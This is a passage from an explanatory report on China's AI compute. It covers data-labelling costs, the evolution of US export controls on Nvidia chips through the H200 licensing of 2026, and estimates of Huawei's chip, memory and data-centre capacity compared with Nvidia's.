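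| Basic labellers in Jiangsu, 2026 | $2.40 to $3.20 | $2.4 to $3.2 million |
| Surge AI contractors | About $30 | About $30 million |
| Lawyers, advertised rate in October 2026 | $400 | $400 million |

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $480 million on compute for the final training runs of all the models it released in 2024. Any difference between the Chinese and overseas wage bills is tiny by comparison, and it favours OpenAI. Even if OpenAI paid $30 an hour, hiring in Jiangsu would save about $27 million, or less than 6 per cent of the cost of those runs. Contractors' fees would raise these bills, but probably not enough to change the comparison.

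The saving would matter more to a small Chinese start-up. MiniMax spent roughly $140 million on research compute in a comparable year, so paying $30 an hour instead of local wages for a million hours of labelling would add nearly a fifth of that amount to its costs. Cheap labelling can help such a company compete, but it does not give the company a cost advantage over American companies that hire labellers abroad.

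Zhu and Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that major labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was 3.1 times the compute cost of the final training runs for several leading models. But they counted sales to all customers and left out the experiments that take up most research compute. If final runs made up about a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI, labelling would cost roughly 30 per cent as much as research compute.

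*Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, a recruitment company's guide, repeats an estimate that each major laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on data labelling. The figure comes by way of a labelling company, which has an interest in making the market look large. If the estimate is right, the cost of experts could affect what developers can afford, while the cost of basic labellers would remain small.

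### Where cheap labelling could still help China

The 2018 argument is strongest for systems that perceive or act in the physical world. Self-driving cars need labelled recordings of the roads they will use. Robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from, so developers pay people to record movements, and they can get more hours of recordings where wages are lower. American companies can hire abroad too, but they can't easily get recordings from Chinese streets and factories.

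China's early advantage is clearest in surveillance. Chinese start-ups made up a third of the world market for computer vision in 2017, more than American ones, according to The New York Times. Cheap labelling may have helped, but *Faces for cookware*, a 2019 report in Lincoln Daily News, also credited weak privacy laws, which made it easier to collect images of people. If the advantage came from access to those images, higher pay for labellers would not have removed it.

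The low pay of basic labellers helps little with medical scans, which specialists have to label. The state could contribute more by getting hospitals to share scans and agree on how to label them. Wu and colleagues argue that the Chinese government invests in data because it believes it is behind in AI but has an advantage in data. American officials take the possibility of such an advantage seriously. Cory (2026), a trade consultant, testified at an April hearing of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on China's strategy for "data dominance".

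No study has measured how much labelling affects the gap between Chinese and American models, in language or in these other fields. Banerjee and colleagues compared kinds of data, not countries. Megvii's spending and the bakery till show that labels can improve a recognition system, but not that an American company with the same budget would have done worse.

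## What the US chip rules forbid and how they changed

The US government decides which AI chips Chinese companies may buy, and it has changed the rules several times since 2022. In early December 2026 the rules allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese companies under licence. But few H200s had reached mainland China, because the Chinese government kept most of them out and Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

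### Licences, the Entity List and goods made abroad

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence to export goods that matter to national security. BIS can change its rules under this law without first asking for public comment, which helps explain why the rules have changed so often.

A seller can export a chip that requires a licence if BIS and other agencies approve the application. Under a "presumption of denial", the agencies refuse unless they see a strong reason to agree, while under case-by-case review they start with no such presumption. The H200 still needs a licence, but in 2026 BIS changed how it reviews the applications.

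Sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, as well as to buyers in China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed the requirement for subsidiaries in guidance of 31 May 2026. That requirement dates from November 2023. Exporters had asked whether it still applied because BIS had moved it into a later rule and then declined to enforce that rule, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

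The Entity List restricts sales to named organisations. A seller generally needs a licence to send them any goods covered by US export rules, including goods that other Chinese buyers can get without one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and the chipmaker SMIC since 2020. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 140 more organisations involved in making advanced chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A listed company can try to avoid the restriction by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS extended the list to majority-owned subsidiaries in September 2025, but suspended that change a few weeks later, during a trade truce with China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it.

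TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so these rules would reach few of them if they covered only goods leaving the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or machines. Every leading chip factory uses some of these. TSMC therefore can't send a restricted chip to China without a US licence, even if a Chinese company designed it and no American company takes part in the sale. BIS has much less power over a chip that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese customer, because the chip doesn't cross a border and American inspectors can't visit the factory.

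A chip factory might not know what a customer's design is for. Under a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. They can do this, for example, if BIS has approved the designer.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP):

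TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so a speed means little without the bit length. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Either way its TPP is 15,832. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data, but BIS doesn't count that gain.

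A limit on TPP alone would leave a loophole, because a buyer could connect many small chips, each under the limit. BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so BIS treats it as strictly as a much larger chip.

The table gives the limits BIS set for data-centre chips in October 2023. A chip is restricted if it meets both conditions in any row. BIS treats chips in the upper band most strictly, while sellers could ship some chips in the lower band after notifying BIS.

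| Band | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Nvidia's specifications are enough to classify its three best-known chips.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
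|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper band |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below every limit |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper band |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. It kept the H100's large piece of silicon but disabled much of its processing power, which lowered both TPP and density. The H20's TPP is 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400.

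The H20 is better than its TPP suggests, because the 2023 limits don't count memory speed. It can move about 4,000 gigabytes per second between memory and processor, compared with 3,350 for the H100. When a model generates an answer, the processor often spends more time waiting for data than calculating, so the H20 is much better at running models than at training them. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and even faster memory than the H20, at 4,800 gigabytes per second.

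### Memory and chipmaking machines

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tries to stop China from making its own substitutes. The October 2022 rule restricted machines for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping the Chinese factories that produce them. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the controls on machines that December and added separate controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

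BIS restricts HBM whose data speed divided by its area is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and all the HBM in production at the time exceeded that. An HBM3 stack, for instance, delivers 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The limit applies to memory sold separately. Memory built into an AI chip comes under the rules for that chip, so a Chinese company could legally buy an H20 with HBM inside but not the same memory to put in a Huawei chip.

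A ban on chips cuts supply as soon as shipments stop. A ban on chipmaking machines takes longer to have an effect, because a chipmaker can keep using the machines it has for years. It is held back only when it needs spare parts, wants to expand or tries to print finer circuits. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds up production sooner, once the buyer has used up its stock.

Controls on chipmaking machines and memory are likely to matter for longer than controls on chips, because machines and memory are harder to replace. The United States stopped H20 chip sales and allowed them again within about three months, and nobody could build a chip factory in that time. To replace the machines, Chinese companies would have to learn to build their own versions of equipment such as ASML's EUV machines.

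These controls also depend on other countries. Important chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, which BIS exempted from parts of the 2024 rule because they have their own export controls. BIS did not give South Korea a similar exemption for memory, so SK Hynix and Samsung need US permission to sell HBM to China.

### From the A100 to the H20, 2022 to 2025

The table shows the strongest Nvidia data-centre chip that Chinese companies could legally buy in each period.

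| Period | Chip | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Before the autumn of 2022 | A100 | 4,992 |
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | A800, then H800 | 4,992, then 15,832 |
| Early 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,368 |
| April to July 2025 | H20 sales stopped | – |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20, with a licence | 2,368 |
| Since January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 15,832 |

The October 2022 rule was meant to keep advanced computing from China's military and surveillance agencies (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It restricted a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 for calculating speed and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed its chips' connections to 400 gigabytes per second and sold them as the A800 and H800. The H800 had the same score for calculating speed as the H100, so for most of 2023 Chinese developers could legally buy chips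 that calculated as fast as the best American ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that loophole in October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test from the 2022 controls, added a performance density test, and extended the licence requirement to more countries. BIS said it wanted to limit China's ability both to buy and to make chips that matter for military advantage, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total processing performance is about 15 per cent of the H800's.

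In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control AI chips worldwide. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and quantity limits for most others. It also restricted exports of the weights of some closed models. Chinese companies already needed a licence for these chips, so the rule would have affected them mainly by making it harder to get chips through other countries.

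The diffusion rule never took full effect. Chip companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS removed most of the rule in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026) but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

BIS stopped H20 sales in April 2025 without changing the TPP limits. It sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the H20 and any other chip with similar memory or connection speeds. Nvidia told investors the government had said it was worried the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

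The administration reversed the decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the White House. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal on rare-earth magnets. The next month, the government said it would take 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China. The chip didn't change between the two decisions, so its technical risk can't explain both.

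Beijing then made the H20 hard to sell. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the chip could be tracked or switched off remotely, which Nvidia denied. Officials later discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025.

### The H200 decision and its conditions

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the US government. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that Trump called the payment a tariff. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times the H20's.

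The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Case-by-case review now applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits, while AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is just under the TPP limit. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and memory speed of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

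The seller must also meet conditions meant to protect American customers. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Exports to China must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips of the same or a more advanced generation that American customers need. There is also a limit on quantity:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP sold for use in the United States

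The rule limits total exports of each chip since its launch to half the number sold for use in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for US use, it could export up to 500,000. It couldn't use this route for a chip made only for China, because that chip would have no US sales.

The seller must also certify that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, describe the buyer's security measures, and name any customers in China and six other countries who will use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. These tests can confirm a chip's speed, but the checks on its users depend heavily on information from the Chinese buyer, which is hard to verify after the chip is exported.

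The rule covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to bring the chips there from Taiwan before it sends them to China. The government can then collect the 25 per cent as an import tariff. It probably chose this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The rule is also more lenient on chip sales to a Chinese company in China than on sales to its data centres elsewhere. BIS reviews an H200 sale to ByteDance in Beijing case by case, but it still presumes denial for a sale of the same chip to ByteDance in Malaysia.

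### How many H200s China let in

Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips by May 2026, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, but China's government held up the orders. The NDRC, China's planning agency, has to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement covered both mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

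Beijing relaxed its restrictions a little in August. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. The US had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of these outside the mainland to support Chinese chipmakers, and regulators suggested Hong Kong, which has separate customs. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so it was one of the few places where companies could satisfy both governments. But Tom's Hardware noted that Hong Kong didn't have enough electricity to run the chips.

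Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If all ten approved companies had received that many, the mainland would have had about 100,000, a tenth of the million they could have bought if each had permission for 100,000.

Nvidia's accounts suggest a similar number. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. The sales can't have included most of the stock in Hong Kong, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each. The price is an assumption, and some of the chips sold may have stayed in Hong Kong, so tens of thousands is a safer estimate for the mainland than any exact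 figure.

Although Chinese buyers had reasons to want the chips, their government had reasons to distrust the supply. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes a complaint about the export restrictions from Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute. He said Washington "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". The H20's history supports part of this complaint, though by 2026 Beijing was blocking chips that Washington had approved.

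### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. Colette Kress, the finance chief who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, came closest to explaining it. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes him as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

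That remark could refer to pressure from either government. Nvidia had little reason to send more chips while hundreds of thousands were waiting in Hong Kong. It also faced American questions about its compliance with export rules, and it set up a board committee on national security and export controls on the day it announced the halt. Nvidia's statements don't show which of these mattered more.

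Nvidia's forecast of no data-centre revenue from China may not mean that sales there have stopped for good. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company made a similar forecast in August and then sold $2.4 billion worth of chips. Jensen Huang returned as chief executive later in November and was still defending sales to China on 2 December, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

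### The rules in force in early December 2026

Nvidia's halt was a company decision, so the 2023 chip limits, the controls on machines and HBM, and case-by-case review for the H200 all still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added another rule on 19 November. It restricts the use of chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the limits on shipping chips.

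The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It also gives chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a processor isn't restricted. The rule, which BIS calls an "interim final rule", took effect as soon as BIS published it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise it. The bills on chip exports before Congress are only proposals.

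## Counts of chips, factories and data centres

Nobody publishes a full count of the AI chips in China or the United States, so analysts estimate each country's compute from company accounts, customs records, power supplies and satellite images. China has about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to the newest estimate, from October 2026. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, is on course to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

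### How analysts count compute

An analyst multiplies the number of chips of each type by the performance of that type, then adds up the results:

total compute = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …

Here n is the number of chips and p is the performance of one chip relative to Nvidia's H100. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the usual way to get p is to divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's B300 as about 2.5 H100s and the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, as 0.76. A data centre with 100,000 Ascend 910Cs therefore has 76,000 "H100-equivalents".

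The number of chips is harder to find. For Nvidia, dividing revenue by price gives a rough figure. Epoch AI relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Huawei discloses much less, so Epoch estimates how many chips the company could make with the memory it can get. Chip counts can be checked against power supply by dividing the megawatts a company says it uses by the power each installed chip needs, which gives roughly the number of chips it can run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes this method for OpenAI.

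The result also depends on the bit length of the numbers used. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) put Inner Mongolia's computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 367,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit numbers, but only about 183,000 if it refers to 8-bit numbers.

Peak speeds also overstate how well Chinese chips perform in practice. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60 per cent as well as an H100, although its peak speed is 76 per cent of the H100's.

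Counts can also include chips that nobody is using. The H200s in storage in Hong Kong in November came to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than two thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Official sales figures miss smuggled chips, which Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Customs records don't show when a Chinese company rents chips abroad.

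### Nvidia and Huawei

McGuire's analysis, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025, compares the chips that Nvidia and Huawei planned to release. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in total processing performance (TPP), and McGuire expected the gap to reach 17 times by the second half of 2027. Huawei's planned chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, had a lower TPP than the earlier 910C.

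To estimate total output, McGuire also had to assume how many chips each company would make. The table compares those assumptions with Epoch AI's later estimates, in millions of chips.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, McGuire | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Nvidia, Epoch AI | 4.5 | 5.9 | – |
| Huawei, McGuire's middle case | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Huawei, McGuire's high case | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
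| Huawei, Epoch AI | 0.8 | 1.5 | – |

McGuire called the high case "very aggressive", but Epoch later arrived at the same number for 2025. Even in the high case, Huawei would produce only 5 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The analysis leaves out other companies, such as Google in the United States and Cambricon in China. McGuire, who argues for keeping the export controls, thinks including them would widen the American lead.

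Epoch's figures for 2026 are close to McGuire's high case. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal about 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is on average less than a sixth as powerful. Even at the extremes of Epoch's range, Huawei's chips provide only 6 per cent as much computing power in total as Nvidia's.

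Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites an even lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. Epoch's figure converts to about 350,000. The estimates differ by more than a factor of two, though the two organisations may rate the chips differently.

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR, in mass production since early in the year, has cheaper and slower memory than the 950DT, which is due in the last quarter. The processor performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half as many as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is five times as fast as the 950 on 8-bit numbers and nearly seven times as fast on 4-bit numbers. Its memory is only twice as fast as the 950DT's, at 8,000 gigabytes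 per second compared with 4,000.

Epoch expects the gap in 4-bit speed to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, close to McGuire's forecast. The gap may not keep widening after that. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly been delayed to 2028, and Epoch thinks the Rubin Ultra chip could be 9 to 18 times as fast as the chip Huawei will have by then.

### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

A country can own many chips without having enough of them in one place to train a very large model. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) therefore examines one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The paper estimates the data centre's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

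They worked this out mainly from satellite images of the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units show roughly how much power a building can use. They left out one of the site's three zones because it had so few cooling towers that it probably held no powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computer equipment.

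Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. In one image, water vapour was rising from a cooling tower. In others, coloured "ghosts" around the fans suggested they were moving, because a satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the three working buildings at 170 megawatts, after allowing for local reports that about 76 per cent of the area's server racks are in use. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. On that assumption, the buildings would hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.

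Each step adds uncertainty, and the final estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3 and 12 per cent of that site's capacity.

Horinger is large by Chinese standards. In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. But Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres shows that a Google site in Nebraska had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, two years before Horinger reached that size. The capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since then. A fourth building should raise Horinger's total to about 104,000 in late December 2026, and a fifth to about 141,000 in early 2028.

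### Each country's share of the world's compute

The newest national figures come from Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis, reported in 商傳媒's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). The United States had acquired 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and its share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the compute, so the average chip in China was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

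Epoch relied mainly on customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Chips that Huawei packages in China do not appear in Taiwanese records, so the figure for China's share depends partly on estimates of Huawei's output, which vary widely.

American firms also lead when AI compute is counted by owner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Stanford's estimate of 96 per cent for American firms is higher because it counts chips by designer, not by owner.

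Lists of large data centres are less useful for comparing countries. In July 2026 China had three of the world's 60 largest AI sites, finished or under construction (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). But the 60 sites accounted for only about 27 per cent of deployed AI compute, so the list is a poor measure of AI compute in a country that spreads its chips over many smaller sites.

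### Matching 100,000 Nvidia chips

Suppose an American company builds a cluster of 100,000 B300s. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, it has 250,000 in total. An Ascend 950DT provides about 0.505 (1,000 divided by 1,979), so a Chinese company would need

250,000 / 0.505 ≈ 495,000 chips.

Epoch projects that the fifth building at Horinger, due in early 2028, will add 135 megawatts for about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server's power. At that rate, 495,000 chips would need about 880 megawatts.

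Epoch estimated in January 2026 that 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts, or at least 0.67 kilowatts each. At that rate, the Nvidia cluster's 250,000 H100-equivalents would need about 170 megawatts. This figure is rough because the average includes older chips and other companies' designs, and B300s could differ somewhat. Even so, the Huawei cluster would need roughly five times as much power.

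The answer changes a lot if the Chinese company needs to match something other than 8-bit speed.

| What the Huawei cluster has to match | Ascend 950DTs needed | Power in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 8-bit numbers | 495,000 | 880 |
| Speed on 4-bit numbers | 675,000 | 1,200 |
| Memory speed | 200,000 | 355 |

Epoch assumes prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, matching the 8-bit speed of a $4 billion B300 cluster would take about $9.9 billion in 950DT chips. Matching its memory speed would take $4 billion, the same as the Nvidia cluster. These figures don't account for Huawei's weaker software, which would raise the number of chips needed.

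China has plenty of electricity, so chips are a harder constraint than power. Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, too few to match even this one cluster's 8-bit computing speed.

### Lithography, yields and memory

Huawei can't easily make up for weak chips by producing more of them. Without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes, which slows production and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch expects SMIC to stay at about half of TSMC's density until 2030.

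China is trying to build its own EUV machines. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* mentions reports that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. A prototype needs much more work before it can run reliably in a factory, and Epoch doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to be ready before 2030.

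SMIC also has to throw away many of the chips it makes. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, and a simple model gives the share of chips that work, called the yield, as

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area. Epoch gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of these work, D is about 0.0026, and only 12 per cent of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would work.

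This probably explains why Huawei made the Ascend 950 smaller. The 910C has two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. At the same defect rate, about 18 per cent of the larger pieces and 35 per cent of the smaller ones would work. More of the smaller pieces also fit on each wafer, so SMIC would get roughly three times as many working ones per wafer. The 35 per cent is close to the rumoured yield of 30 per cent on SMIC's newest process, but neither number is a measurement.

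Huawei's past output is not a reliable guide to what SMIC can do. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. It is unclear how many of Huawei's 910Cs used them.

In 2026 high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei more than anything else. The table shows where Epoch thinks the memory for the year's chips comes from.

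| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 export controls, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The figures for smuggled memory are much less certain. Epoch inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors and calls the result speculative.

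Chinese HBM production is growing fast. The main producer, CXMT, used about 5,000 wafers a month for it at the end of 2025 and could use 100,000 a month in 2028, according to the research company SemiAnalysis. Epoch calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. But Nvidia's chips do more calculation per gigabyte of memory than Huawei's, 2.7 times as much in 2026 and about nine times in 2028. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

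With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would therefore make only about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Measured by memory speed instead, the figure is 3.2 per cent. These forecasts could be too low if Huawei puts slower memory in more of its chips, as it did with the 950PR. But even on very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

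### Chinese chips in the Chinese market

Chinese chips have gained ground quickly in China. CSIS cites a projection by TrendForce, a market research company, that they will make up 50 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed. Alibaba, one of Huawei's domestic competitors, has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own Zhenwu 810E chips, and at least nine Chinese companies have passed 10,000 AI chips in shipments or orders.

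Chinese chipmakers' market share can rise without any increase in their production. If Chinese companies bought one million domestic chips and two million foreign ones, the domestic share would be a third. If they then bought only one million foreign chips, the domestic share would rise to half, even with domestic sales unchanged. Both governments have held back Nvidia's sales, which probably explains some of the gain. Huawei's output is also growing, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to an expected 1.5 million in 2026.

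Chinese suppliers' share of China's market for chipmaking machines rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and reached 40 per cent for machines that etch silicon or coat it with thin films. Many of these machines probably make older kinds of chips, and none replaces EUV lithography.

### Running and training models on Huawei chips

DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. The company didn't have to train the model on those chips, which is much harder than using them to serve it.

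A developer can run a finished model on many small groups of chips, each with its own copy. The groups serve different users and work independently, so if a chip fails, the other groups keep running. The work also divides into two stages that suit different hardware. Reading the user's question takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory speed, and Huawei designed the 950PR for this stage. Writing the answer requires repeatedly fetching the model's weights from memory, which suits the 950DT, whose memory is about as fast as the H100's.

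In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks. They must combine their results after each step before starting the next, so one slow chip or congested connection can hold up all the others. Even if each chip failed only once every five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 would have a failure about every 53 minutes, and each one could force the developer to restart from the last saved version.

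Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them closely. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs and provides about 290 H100-equivalents, compared with about 180 for a rack of 72 B300s. The newer Atlas 950 system is meant to link 8,192 chips, but distant chips share connections, so its real speed will depend on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips.

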